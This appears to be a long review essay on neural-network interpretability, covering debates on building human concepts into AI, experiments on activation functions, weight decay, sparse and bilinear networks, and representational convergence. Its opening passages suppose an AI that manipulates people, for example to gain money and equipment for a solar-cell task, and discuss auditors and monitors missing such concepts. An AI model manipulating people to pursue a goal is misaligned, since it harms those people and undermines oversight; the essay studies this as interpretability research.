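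The learned part may then contain the same concepts as the skeleton. Mayer had suggested that designers who knew how a system stored its concepts could find the smallest set it needed for a task, so that it never thought about, say, how to manipulate people. In discussion with Mayer, Byrnes considered a version in which designers put everything about people in a separate module by hand. But people are part of the environment, so an algorithm that can look at a street and learn that there are cars will also learn that there are people, and one that can figure out an engine can figure out human psychology. The other modules could therefore also contain concepts of people. If the designers disconnected the separate module, the system might still manipulate people using what it had learned elsewhere.

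A technical task would not rule out concepts about people either. Byrnes gave the example of designing a better solar cell. The most effective approach may include manipulating people, because that could bring in money and equipment for more experiments. A search for concepts that help with solar cells could therefore select concepts about human psychology too.

In the animal network, the designers might reserve one unit for "trunk" and train it on photographs in which people had marked the trunks. The other units would still receive the same pixels. If some of them responded to grey wrinkled cylinders, and this helped identify elephants, training would strengthen that response. An auditor who looked only at the reserved unit would then miss part of how the network used trunks to identify elephants.

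Wentworth's argument also raises a problem for people who use it to support a skeleton. Naming a reserved place "tree" doesn't guarantee that it responds to trees, so somebody has to check what activates it. If it responded to green textures instead, the rule that counts trees would count green textures. Still, the designers would know which part to test and what to test it for, and this would take far less work than going through a billion nameless parts. A skeleton could therefore be worth having even if its labels can't be trusted without testing.

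Others accept that readers need familiar concepts but expect learning to provide them. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* predicts that an AI's world model will form a separate module made up of many smaller modules, which share a consistent format and represent concepts people recognise. If so, people who worked out the format might be able to interpret the whole world model at once, and a million nonsense variable names would be much less of an obstacle. But the prediction depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis and on networks storing shared concepts in a uniform way, which Wentworth's results don't establish.

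### Whether the genome supplies concepts

The human brain might be a precedent for building in human concepts. People reliably come to care about their families, fear death and resent cheats, and evolution must have had some part in this. If the genome builds those concepts into the brain, designers might be able to do something similar.

Turner argued that the genome can't do so directly. People probably keep their model of the world in the cortex, which probably starts out with random connections, and each person's concepts form during their lifetime. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. The genome therefore can't specify a circuit that becomes active whenever someone thinks about death, for the same reason that designers can't write the rule about trees. It can specify circuits connected to the senses, because nerves such as those from the eye are in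 predictable places. For example, it could specify a circuit that detects cute faces and triggers a reward.

Turner argued that at least one of three possibilities must be true. The genome may locate learned concepts in a way that AI designers could also use. It may locate them in a way that designers can't copy. Or it may be unable to refer directly to the great majority of interesting concepts, which is what Turner believed.

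Turner objected to the idea that concepts might form in reliable positions relative to one another, such as edges, then shapes, then people, because the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual location of "person" would miss it in them, so they should lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to provide. This is a good argument against finding concepts by location, but it doesn't rule out every other method. One commenter suggested that the genome could in effect store a few examples of a tree and connect to whichever neuron responded to them most. This would only require distinguishing "tree" from the brain's other concepts, not defining it. Turner thought such schemes were possible but unlikely. He put the chance that the genome reaches several interesting mental events at about 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with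 the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* offers a way around the same problem, using the example of goslings, which follow whatever conspicuous object they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes proposes that a simple innate visual system detects something roughly like a mother. It then sends a training signal that tunes a second circuit, which has access to everything the gosling is learning to see, to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. When the period ends, the tuning stops, and the gosling has a detector for its own mother. Because the innate system is imprecise, boots and boxes can also trigger it. Byrnes considers this account plausible but says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

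In this account, the genome fixes where the detector sends its output, and experience determines what it responds to. Other innate circuits can use the output without information about where the concept of the mother formed.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes's longer treatment, gives fear of spiders as another example. A person's brainstem reacts to something that skitters, and a learning circuit searches for whatever in the person's understanding of the world predicts this reaction. A simplified version shows how the circuit could find an unlabelled concept. Suppose the learned activity has three entries, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the circuit predicts alarm as p = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃. The weights start at zero. After each experience, each weight changes by 0.5·(s − p)·h, where h is that weight's entry and s is 1 if the brainstem raised the alarm and 0 if it didn't.

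| Experience | Activity (h₁, h₂, h₃) | Alarm (s) | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the basement | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | (0.50, 0.50, 0) |
| Basement without a spider | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0.25, 0.50, 0) |
| Spider in the garden | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | (0.25, 0.75, 0.25) |
| Garden without a spider | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0.25, 0.75, 0.13) |

If these experiences repeat, the weights approach (0, 1, 0). The circuit now responds mainly to the second entry, the one for spiders, although nothing specified in advance which entry that was. Anything that activates this entry can then set off the alarm, such as hearing that there is a spider behind you.

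The circuit might also connect the alarm to the wrong thing, such as Taylor Swift if the person is daydreaming about her when the spider appears. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider before the learning happens. He considers the innate detectors and the learning circuits "rock-solid", but expects his explanations of specific social instincts, which build on them, to be oversimplified at best.

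Asterisk describes some independent support for Byrnes's theory. In a 2012 computational model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, an infant starts with a detector for one thing making another move. Using this detector, the infant learns to recognise hands and can then learn to judge where people are looking, because eyes tend to point towards hands. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly where Byrnes places the innate circuits. One would expect this pattern if evolution built many specialised signals and one general learner. But it doesn't show that the signals find concepts in the way Byrnes proposes, and Asterisk calls the theory far from validated in its details.

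*The heritability of human values* (2022) argues that the heritability of people's psychological traits is evidence against Turner's wider theory. A reply in the comments explains that learning from scratch is compatible with an innate architecture and with innate rewards that change with age, as when sex drive rises at puberty. Genes could therefore cause differences in people's values by changing the strength or timing of a reward signal. Heritability is evidence that genes matter, but it doesn't show whether people inherit a concept or a signal that leads them to learn it.

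A critic of Turner's essay argued that a lot of control circuitry evolved before the cortex, and that evolution connected the cortex to it through signals from inside the body. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off an old bodily fear response. The critic concluded that the genome has access to many beliefs that matter for survival. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed the older circuitry, but asked for evidence that the access extends to abstract concepts. The dispute is partly about what counts as access, because both sides describe simple innate signals that become connected to learned ideas.

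If Turner and Byrnes are right, the brain is a better precedent for building in signals than for building in concepts. AI designers could reserve an output for "tree" and train it on examples, while letting the network form the concept anywhere inside it. That would give a monitor a fixed place to read from without anyone having to define a tree. But the output would be only as good as its examples, like the gosling's detector, and it would have to keep learning as the network changed. A commenter on Byrnes's account of social instincts points out that a parent's detector for "my kid" has to keep learning as the child grows. The parent's representations change too, so a detector that stopped learning would slowly become less accurate. In an AI system that learned quickly, this could happen much sooner.

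## Does readable structure come from learning or from the designer's choices?

Designers who build no human concepts, such as "tree", into a network still make choices that affect how it organises itself. They choose an activation function, whether to penalise large weights, and how many connections each unit may have. These choices are not part of the feedback the network learns from. Several recent experiments change one such choice and compare the structures that training produces.

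### Activation functions with no preferred direction

An activation function that acts on each unit separately makes the units' axes special. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) changed which directions were special to test whether a network's representations would line up with them. The networks were small autoencoders, which compress an image through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. In the main example, the narrow layer had 24 units, and Bird applied tanh, which squashes any number to between −1 and 1, along 48 chosen directions instead of the units' own axes. Bird then swept a cone through the space of activations and counted the images whose activity fell inside it. After training, the count tended to peak when the cone pointed along a chosen direction. These peaks were absent before training, and the activity did not gather around the units' axes. Single units therefore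 seem to be special only because designers usually apply the activation function to them one at a time.

In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird removed the special directions altogether. Ordinary tanh squashes each unit's value separately. The replacement squashes only the length of the whole list of values:

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

For the input (3, 4), which has length 5, ordinary tanh gives about (0.995, 0.999), which is almost on the diagonal between the two axes. The replacement gives about (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way as the input. The two functions give the same output for inputs along either axis, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of having special directions.

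Bird trained five autoencoders with ordinary tanh and five with the replacement, all on the same small colour photographs. Each had 18 units in its narrow layer and no preferred directions anywhere else in the network. The narrow layer came before any activation function, so tanh could affect its activity only through training, by making some arrangements more useful to the later layers, and not by squashing it into clusters directly. The activity collected into narrow beams along the axes or diagonally between them with ordinary tanh, but stayed mostly smooth and round with the replacement.

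Bird also counted the points near a plane through two of the axes. During training, the count rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh but stayed near 2,000 with the replacement. Part of this rise is double counting, because a point on one axis lies in all 17 planes that contain that axis. Bird found a similar contrast with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

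Bird concludes that alignment with single units is "stimulated by design choices" and does not arise spontaneously from learning. The experiments support this well for small autoencoders, which counts against the idea that feedback alone determines where a network's features lie. Learning still plays a part, because the activation function provides many special directions and the ones each network would use seemed to be fixed early in training. Bird attributes that step to spontaneous symmetry breaking.

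The case is weaker for distinct parts in general. In deeper autoencoders with three hidden layers, several of the networks without preferred directions also formed clusters, at angles unrelated to the axes. Bird thinks the task produced these clusters. Distinct clusters therefore don't have to line up with a network's units, just as the pentagon of features didn't. Bird also judged the structure mostly from density plots, and showed that the plotting method can produce faint patches along the axes even from random data.

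In this second paper, Bird did not test whether people could name the clusters, although Bird reported in the earlier one that some units responded to a single recognisable category. Preliminary results suggest that networks with stronger clustering rebuilt the images less accurately. If that holds up, an activation function that makes a network easier to read may somewhat reduce its performance.

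Language models are much larger than these autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that an ordinary language model's computation can be described as sparsely using its individual units, in the layers with an activation function, as using the entries of a sparse autoencoder. They used these units to trace circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. This result would be expected if activation functions encourage features to line up with units, but a direct test would require a similar language model with no preferred directions.

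### Identical answers from different internals

Even a network with special axes can arrange its features in many ways without changing its answers. Theiss and colleagues catalogued these rearrangements for networks with one hidden layer and worked out how far they can alter a network's representational geometry, the pattern of similarities between its responses to different inputs. Researchers often use this geometry to compare networks with each other or with brains. They calculate the similarity of two responses by multiplying the two lists of activity entry by entry and adding up the products.

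Suppose the animal network has one unit for trunks and one for fins. An outdoor elephant and an indoor elephant both give (1, 0), and an outdoor fish gives (0, 1). The two elephants have a similarity of 1, and the outdoor elephant and the fish have a similarity of 0. Now add a third unit that has activity 3 for outdoor photographs and 0 for indoor ones. Its outgoing weight is zero, so the network's answers stay the same. But the outdoor elephant is now (1, 0, 3) and the fish is (0, 1, 3), so their similarity is 9, while that of the two elephants is still 1. A researcher looking at these similarities would conclude that the network sorts photographs by setting.

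Theiss and colleagues proved that every change in their catalogue amounts to adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or undoing one of these. The more spare units a network has, the more its geometry can vary. For a ReLU network tested on P inputs, none of which is a simple mixture of the others, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 units beyond the minimum are enough to make the similarities correlate almost perfectly with any target pattern, or with its opposite. For ten photographs, that is 44 spare units.

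This theorem describes what networks could look like, but it doesn't establish how often training produces such networks. It does refute one argument for expecting readable structure, which is that a network must represent its inputs sensibly to give the right answers.

A preference for small weights removes much of this freedom. The outdoor unit's incoming weights add to the total without affecting the answer, so the network with the smallest weights leaves that unit out. The same preference determines how strongly each remaining feature appears. If a unit has incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, only the product wa affects the answer, and for a given product, w² + a² is smallest when the two weights are equal. A feature with a product of 4 then gets weights of 2 and 2, and a feature with a product of 1 gets 1 and 1. The stronger feature's activity is twice as large, so it counts four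 times as much in the similarities, just as it contributes four times as much to the answer. Theiss and colleagues showed that, under some further conditions, only one geometry is left, however many spare units the network has.

Developers already use weight decay to keep weights small, usually for other reasons. Theiss and colleagues did not show that training with weight decay reaches the smallest weights. Still, their result supports the idea that designers can shape internal structure without building in human concepts, because a general rule about weights can determine the geometry that feedback on answers leaves undetermined.

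### How long structure takes to appear

Weight decay also affects when structure forms. Yang's probe can be used to watch for this during training without labels. Yang tracks the ratio β/β_c, where β is the probe's precision and β_c is the critical value at which the probe's symmetric state becomes unstable. Since β_c is 1/λ, where λ is the activity's largest variance, the ratio equals βλ. For example, if the precision stays at 1 while the largest variance grows from 0.5 to 2, the ratio also rises from 0.5 to 2. Separate clusters become the better description when the ratio passes 1.

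Yang tested the ratio on sparse autoencoders, on two methods that learn from unlabelled images, and on a small transformer learning modular arithmetic. The control was a network that learned to tell how far an image had been rotated, a task that gives it no reason to form clusters. The ratio tracked the formation of clusters closely in most of the other cases but only weakly in the control.

The delay was longest in modular arithmetic. The transformer learned to add numbers modulo 97 from 30% of the possible sums, and Yang repeated each run three times. The ratio passed 1 at about step 37, and the transformer had memorised the training sums by about step 250. It began to answer new sums correctly only when its activity separated into clusters, which happened much later with weaker weight decay.

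| Weight decay | Average step at which clusters formed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 |
| 0 | not within 50,000 steps |

Weight decay hardly changed the step at which the ratio passed 1, but it changed the wait afterwards by a factor of more than 16. The feedback was the same in every row. So even if feedback produces structure by itself, a setting chosen by the developer can determine whether that structure appears during any realistic amount of training.

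The ratio is a poor guide to whether structure will form. The runs without weight decay reached a higher ratio than any of the successful runs but never learned to answer new sums. In some image networks, and when Yang attached the probe directly to a language model, the ratio was above 1 before the probe had learned anything. Yang also tested the ratio as an early warning of trouble, with one run per condition. It changed early but did not distinguish harm from improvement. By the second pass through the data, it had moved away from its normal course both in a network whose final accuracy fell from about 55% to 25% and in one whose accuracy rose to 70%.

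Yang trained two kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same language model activity, each with 2,048 dictionary entries. One kind allowed only 64 entries to be active at once. The other only penalised activity, and about 1,000 entries stayed active. Both went through the transition early in training, but the median purity of their entries, meaning how purely they responded to one part of speech, was 0.56 with the strict limit and 0.33 with the penalty. These entries are part of the autoencoders rather than the language model, but the comparison shows that a rule that includes no human concepts can affect how well the resulting parts match human categories.

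### Layers that are only mildly non-linear

A ReLU layer is hard to read from its weights because a unit's effect depends on whether the input switches it on. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) studied bilinear layers, which don't have this switching. A bilinear layer applies two sets of weights to the same input and multiplies the results unit by unit: g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). If designers add a constant to each factor, the layer can be weakly non-linear. For example, (1 + u)(1 + v) = 1 + u + v + uv, and when u and v are both 0.1, the non-linear term uv is only 0.01. Pearce and colleagues left out the constants in most of their networks, so those layers were purely quadratic.

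The advantage for a reader is that standard algebra can take such a layer apart. Any chosen output of the layer equals xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric table of numbers computed from the weights. Such a table always splits into separate patterns v₁, v₂ and so on, at right angles to each other, and the output becomes

λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where each λ is the strength of a pattern. Suppose an output should be high only when a sentence contains both a negation, n, and a negative word, b, so that the layer computes n × b. This equals ¼(n + b)² − ¼(n − b)². If only one of the two is present, the terms are ¼ and −¼, and they cancel. If both are present, the output is 1. A reader who finds these two patterns in the weights can work out the rule without running the network on any text.

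Pearce and colleagues first tried this on networks that recognise handwritten digits. The strongest patterns for the digit 5 picked out its horizontal top stroke and its lower segment. Only a few of the 512 patterns were strong, and discarding all but a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The labels didn't describe strokes, so the networks had learned them from the images.

They also used a puzzle with a known answer, in which a network had to label an image "true" if it closely resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. One pattern in the weights matched the hidden rule and was enough to do the task. The original puzzle used an ordinary network, and the researchers who solved it needed the training data and a hint.

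In a small language model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like the n × b example. When the current word is a negation such as "not" and other features favour a negative next word, the circuit makes a positive next word more likely instead. An approximation using only two patterns had a correlation of 0.66 with the activity of the circuit's output feature. The researchers picked this circuit because it was clear, but across three language models, two-pattern approximations had correlations above 0.75 with the activity of most features on the inputs that activated them.

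Bilinear language models performed as well as standard ones given the same training time, and slightly worse given the same data.

These results support the view that readable parts come from learning. People could find and name the strokes, even though nobody had specified them and they didn't correspond to single units. But the designers had made the strokes easier to find by choosing a layer that can be decomposed algebraically. They also had to know which outputs to analyze. In the digit networks these were the ten digits, but in the language models they came from sparse autoencoders, which are themselves open to doubt.

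Adding noise to the training images also affected the patterns. When Pearce and colleagues trained digit networks without it, some patterns put weight on stray pixels near the edge. The researchers saw this in the weights and designed a border of pixels by hand that made the network misread digits. They could thus predict a fault and trigger it, even though the fault involved nothing that people would count as part of a digit.

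The Max Planck Society's *AI benefits from measured non-linearity* (2026) reports on a different way to limit non-linearity. Researchers in Frankfurt and Heidelberg built models for sequences, such as text or brain recordings, in which only some of the units are non-linear. On many tasks these models did better than fully linear and fully non-linear ones, especially when data were scarce. The non-linear units act as switches between linear ways of processing the input. For example, a model needs such a switch to treat "bank" differently in sentences about money and sentences about rivers.

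A few switches are easier to understand than many, probably because they allow far fewer linear modes. Three on–off switches allow at most eight, which a person could study one by one, while a hundred allow about 10³⁰. In models of brain recordings, the researchers found that slow linear dynamics often handled memory while the non-linear units handled computation. The models learned this split in training, and the researchers could see it because there were few switches.

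The models are evidence that designers can make learned structure easier to follow without giving up performance. The researchers measured performance, but the announcement reports no comparable measure of how well people could read the models. The models also limit how many units are non-linear, not how non-linear each unit is, so they don't test whether a small non-linear correction causes distinct parts to form.

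### Networks with few connections

The most thorough experiments on readability limit the connections between units. In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is in use, so each unit connects to hundreds or thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights had to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A unit with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across many units, so the constraint favors keeping each concept in one place.

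The models learned to predict Python code. To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other unit was frozen at its average activity. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model, meaning one with ordinary connections, that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model while keeping the rest intact badly damaged its performance on the task.

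The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. It uses two units that the model learned in training, without anyone specifying what they should represent. One detects that a quotation mark has opened, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head later uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to predict the closing mark.

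Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. In another task, the model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. The model detected opening brackets and averaged the result over all the preceding text. Suppose it predicts two closing brackets when the average exceeds 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two. But two in 20 symbols give 0.1, so the model should wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. The full sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This part of the model was inspectable, because the researchers understood the circuit well enough to predict behaviour they hadn't yet seen.

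Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, including the quotation and bracket circuits, which they chose because they seemed simple. Each took about a day. They expected the bracket circuit to be hard to trace without examples of the task, because its main parts had 283 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the quotation circuit. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things.

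A small circuit can also mislead, because the search looks for any small set of units that gives the right answers, and the complete model might get those answers in another way. A replication of the main results, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues had warned that freezing units at their average is an imperfect test. The bracket mistake is better evidence for the circuit than its small size, because the complete model made it too.

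In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) picked nonzero weights at random instead of choosing tasks. They removed each weight and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight should matter, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't.

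Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies removes 0.008 of that increase, and restoring it everywhere else removes 0.002, the rule scores 0.8. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required a score of at least 0.75, on average and reliably, over ten samples of text that the rule's author had not seen. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half the text.

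| Model | Share of non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15% |
| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model with the same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, where the sparse model scored about six times higher. This independently supports the idea that sparse connections help. But even in the best model, 85% of the remaining weights had no reliable rule. The dense models could also have readable parts despite their low scores, because their features may be combinations of many weights.

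Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an equally capable dense one. For a network of a given size, making the weights sparser made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger networks with the same number of non-zero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think the method is unlikely ever to produce a model at the frontier of capability.

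They therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, with small translators between their layers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. This result is preliminary and comes from small models, but the method might let developers keep an efficient model and build a readable copy of only the behaviour they worry about.

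### Rules about form and lists of concepts

Sparse connections are a middle position between leaving structure to training and building in a skeleton. The dense and sparse models had the same kind of feedback, but the dense models' circuits were 16 times larger, so feedback alone was not enough to produce circuits as simple as the sparse models had. The sparse models still formed a quotation detector without anyone supplying the concept, so a skeleton wasn't necessary either.

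A rule about form also avoids the problem Byrnes raised, that the rest of a network can learn the concepts its designers have set apart. A limit on connections applies to every unit, so no part of the network is unconstrained. The network can still store a concept twice, but each copy has few connections, and an auditor can follow them.

Such rules only partly fit Sutton's bitter lesson. They follow his warning against building in human ideas about the world, since a limit on connections contains no ideas about code. But Sutton gave the warning because methods that use computation well outperform others, and the sparse transformers use it very badly. Bilinear layers look better by this standard because they add almost no computation, although they also help the reader less, since they make a layer's computation easier to analyse without making its features simpler.

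A skeleton still has an advantage, because designers can attach a monitor to it before training. With a sparse network, somebody has to find each part after training and check what activates it, as we would expect from Wentworth's argument about missing labels. Prior knowledge also helped the researchers who did this for the code models a great deal, because their tasks involved quotation marks, brackets and variable types, which every programmer has words for.

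## Do learned concepts match human ones, and can people learn those that do not?

The sparse models trained on code were an easy test of whether people can read what a network learns, because programmers already had words for quotation marks and brackets. It is harder to find out whether networks form human concepts when nobody has chosen the task to suit those concepts, and whether people can learn the concepts they don't already share with a network.

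The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations become more alike, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. Huh and colleagues suggest this happens because the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. Natural latents would be one account of what that model contains.

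### What the networks agree about

Two networks can hold the same information in different units, so researchers usually compare which inputs produce similar activity in each network. Suppose they give 1,024 photographs to a vision model and the photographs' captions to a language model. For each photograph-caption pair, they list the ten other pairs with the most similar activity in each model. If the two lists share four pairs on average, the score is 0.4. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, which is 10 divided by 1,023.

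In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the original comparison on 204 pairs of models and found two ways in which larger networks can look more alike than they are. First, CKA, a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, gives even unrelated networks a positive score, which rises as the layers get wider. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare (288 for a network with 12 layers and one with 24), so the best match will look good partly by luck.

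To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the photographs and recalculated the best match each time. They counted any score that shuffled captions could plausibly reach as zero. If the real score is 0.5 and shuffled captions can reach 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17.

The correction removed much of the evidence that the overall pattern converges. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, and video models gave similar results. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable networks increasingly place the same things close together, but do not increasingly match in how close they place them.

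In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They connect all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links (999 for 1,000 items) and count the links that both networks share. This score also survives the correction and generally rises with ability. But the shortest set always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so the score still partly measures agreement between close neighbours.

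They also tested distances by giving a shared link less credit when its length differed between the networks. If the lengths differ by 1%, the link keeps 99% of its credit under the most tolerant setting, 37% under the middle one and almost none under the strictest. Agreement weakened as the test became stricter, and the advantage of more capable models faded. Independently trained networks were unlikely to pass the strictest test, so their failure is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

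*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to. That seems fair. The networks represent roughly the same things as similar, but researchers disagree about how much more they share.

### A proof for linear networks

Convergence could have causes other than a shared world. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) offer what they describe as perhaps the first direct proof of the hypothesis, and in their proof the training procedure causes the convergence.

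Training normally uses small random batches of examples and steps of finite size. Ziyin and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, this has the same effect as adding a term to the error:

effective error = L + (η/4) · (average of ‖g‖² over batches)

Here η is the step size and g is the gradient on one batch, the list of rates ∂L/∂w for all the weights. Among networks that give equally good answers, training therefore drifts towards those with the smallest gradients.

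A small example shows why this could make two networks match. Suppose networks A and B each have one linear unit for trunks and one for fins, and each unit should contribute 1 to the output when its feature is fully present. The fin signal arrives with size 1 in both networks, but the trunk signal arrives with size 1 in A and size 4 in B, perhaps because B has a different camera. Let h be the trunk unit's activity and w₂ its outgoing weight, so that h · w₂ = 1. The gradients of the unit's outgoing weights grow with h, and those of its incoming weights grow with w₂. Leaving out factors that all the units share, training favours the smallest h² + w₂², which gives h = 1 in both networks regardless of the size of the incoming signal.

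Weight decay favours the smallest w₁² + w₂² instead, where w₁ is the incoming weight. In A, both weights are 1 and the activity is 1. In B, the weights must multiply to ¼, so each is ½, and the activity is 4 × ½ = 2. B now represents trunks twice as strongly as fins, while A represents them equally.

The theorem extends the first result to linear networks with many layers. Two such networks can receive differently transformed versions of the same data, and every hidden layer of one will still match every hidden layer of the other exactly, apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale. The proof assumes that there is no weight decay, that the step size approaches zero, that the correct answers are a linear function of the input plus random noise, and that training reaches the best possible point. It also assumes that the transformations lose no information, so the theorem doesn't cover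 a camera that can't detect colour.

A second theorem shows that weight decay by itself breaks the match. This is consistent with the finding by Theiss and colleagues that a preference for small weights can leave only one geometry, because their networks receive the same inputs. Developers commonly use weight decay, so the proof of a match can't fully explain why real networks agree. In experiments, Ziyin and colleagues found near-perfect alignment between six-layer networks trained on differently scrambled images of digits, including networks with a non-linear activation function. Two large image transformers trained on the same photographs aligned clearly but imperfectly.

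Two layers can match perfectly even if one is rotated relative to the other, so a perfect match wouldn't show which direction corresponds to trunks. The measure based on shared neighbours has the same limit, because rotating a layer doesn't change which items are close together. Two networks could therefore score a perfect 1 even if people couldn't read either of them.

### From agreement between machines to agreement with people

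Suppose several networks learn to recognise fish from photographs of anglers, and all of them group fish with fingers. The networks would share a category, but it would be "fish or fingers" rather than "fish". Philosophers call the difficulty here the disjunction problem: if two things trigger the same internal state, why does that state represent one of them rather than "one or the other"? *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence between networks can't answer this, so anyone relying on the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a representation. It suggests looking at how a system uses the state in a task.

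A further problem is that most of the networks in these comparisons learned from people. A language model learns from text in which people have already divided the world into categories such as dogs, debts and apologies. If it develops a feature for apologies, that may be because any capable learner would form the concept, or because people write about apologies so often. The feature would appear in either case, so finding it does not show which explanation is right.

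Comparing language models with vision models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Some of the vision models that Gröger and colleagues used had learned from human labels or captions. Others had learned from images alone, but people had still chosen what to photograph and what to center in the frame.

The same caution applies to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which makes one of the most optimistic recent claims about readability. In it, Cammarata revisits InceptionV1, an early image classifier that helped persuade researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts into single units. In a well-known example, one unit in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers could make sense of hardly any units in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata attributes this mostly to faults in the network's design and to weak tools. After making ordinary improvements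 to the design, while keeping the size and training data the same, he finds that 99–100% of the last layer's units are easy to interpret.

This is a large effect for a change that adds no human concepts, though Cammarata presents the essay as informal and its main claim as a working hypothesis. But the last layer of a classifier comes directly before the scores for categories that people chose, so human concepts are most likely to appear there, whether or not they reflect natural divisions in the world.

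### Systems that learned without human text

A cleaner test needs a system that has never learned from human language. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a model of "mountain car", a simple simulation in which a car rolls around in a valley. The model received an image of the car and a random push to the left or right, and learned to predict the next image. The researchers did not give it the car's position. When they plotted its activity for many images, the points lay along a curve, in the same order as the car's positions in the valley. When they moved the activity along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly through the valley.

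So the model had learned to represent position, a concept people also have, and had not learned it from text. But this was an easy test, because position and momentum are almost the only things in the simulated world that could help predict the next image, and the researchers knew to look for them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that there is little research on convergence in models that predict the results of actions.

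Models trained on biological data have recovered a concept people already had and led researchers to a new one. Goodfire reports that a model trained on genomes arranges species on a curved surface that reflects the tree of life, which biologists worked out over generations, partly from anatomy. Another model, trained on the chemical marks that help to switch genes on and off, contained a clean curve that led researchers to a previously unknown class of markers for Alzheimer's disease.

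Chess offers a third kind of test, because the program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. McGrath and colleagues showed in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activity. This is good evidence that some of these concepts come from the game and not from chess books, but weaker evidence that AlphaZero relies on them.

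These examples support a moderate version of the Platonic hypothesis. Systems trained without human text form some human concepts, at least where a concept is very useful for prediction. But researchers mostly found these concepts by checking for ones they already had, which can't show how much else the systems contain.

### Working out an unfamiliar method

Two well-studied cases show what happens when people find something unexpected. The older one is the wave-based method for modular addition that Mayer gave as an example. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer implements it.

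The network treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle instead of the angle itself, and combines them by a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

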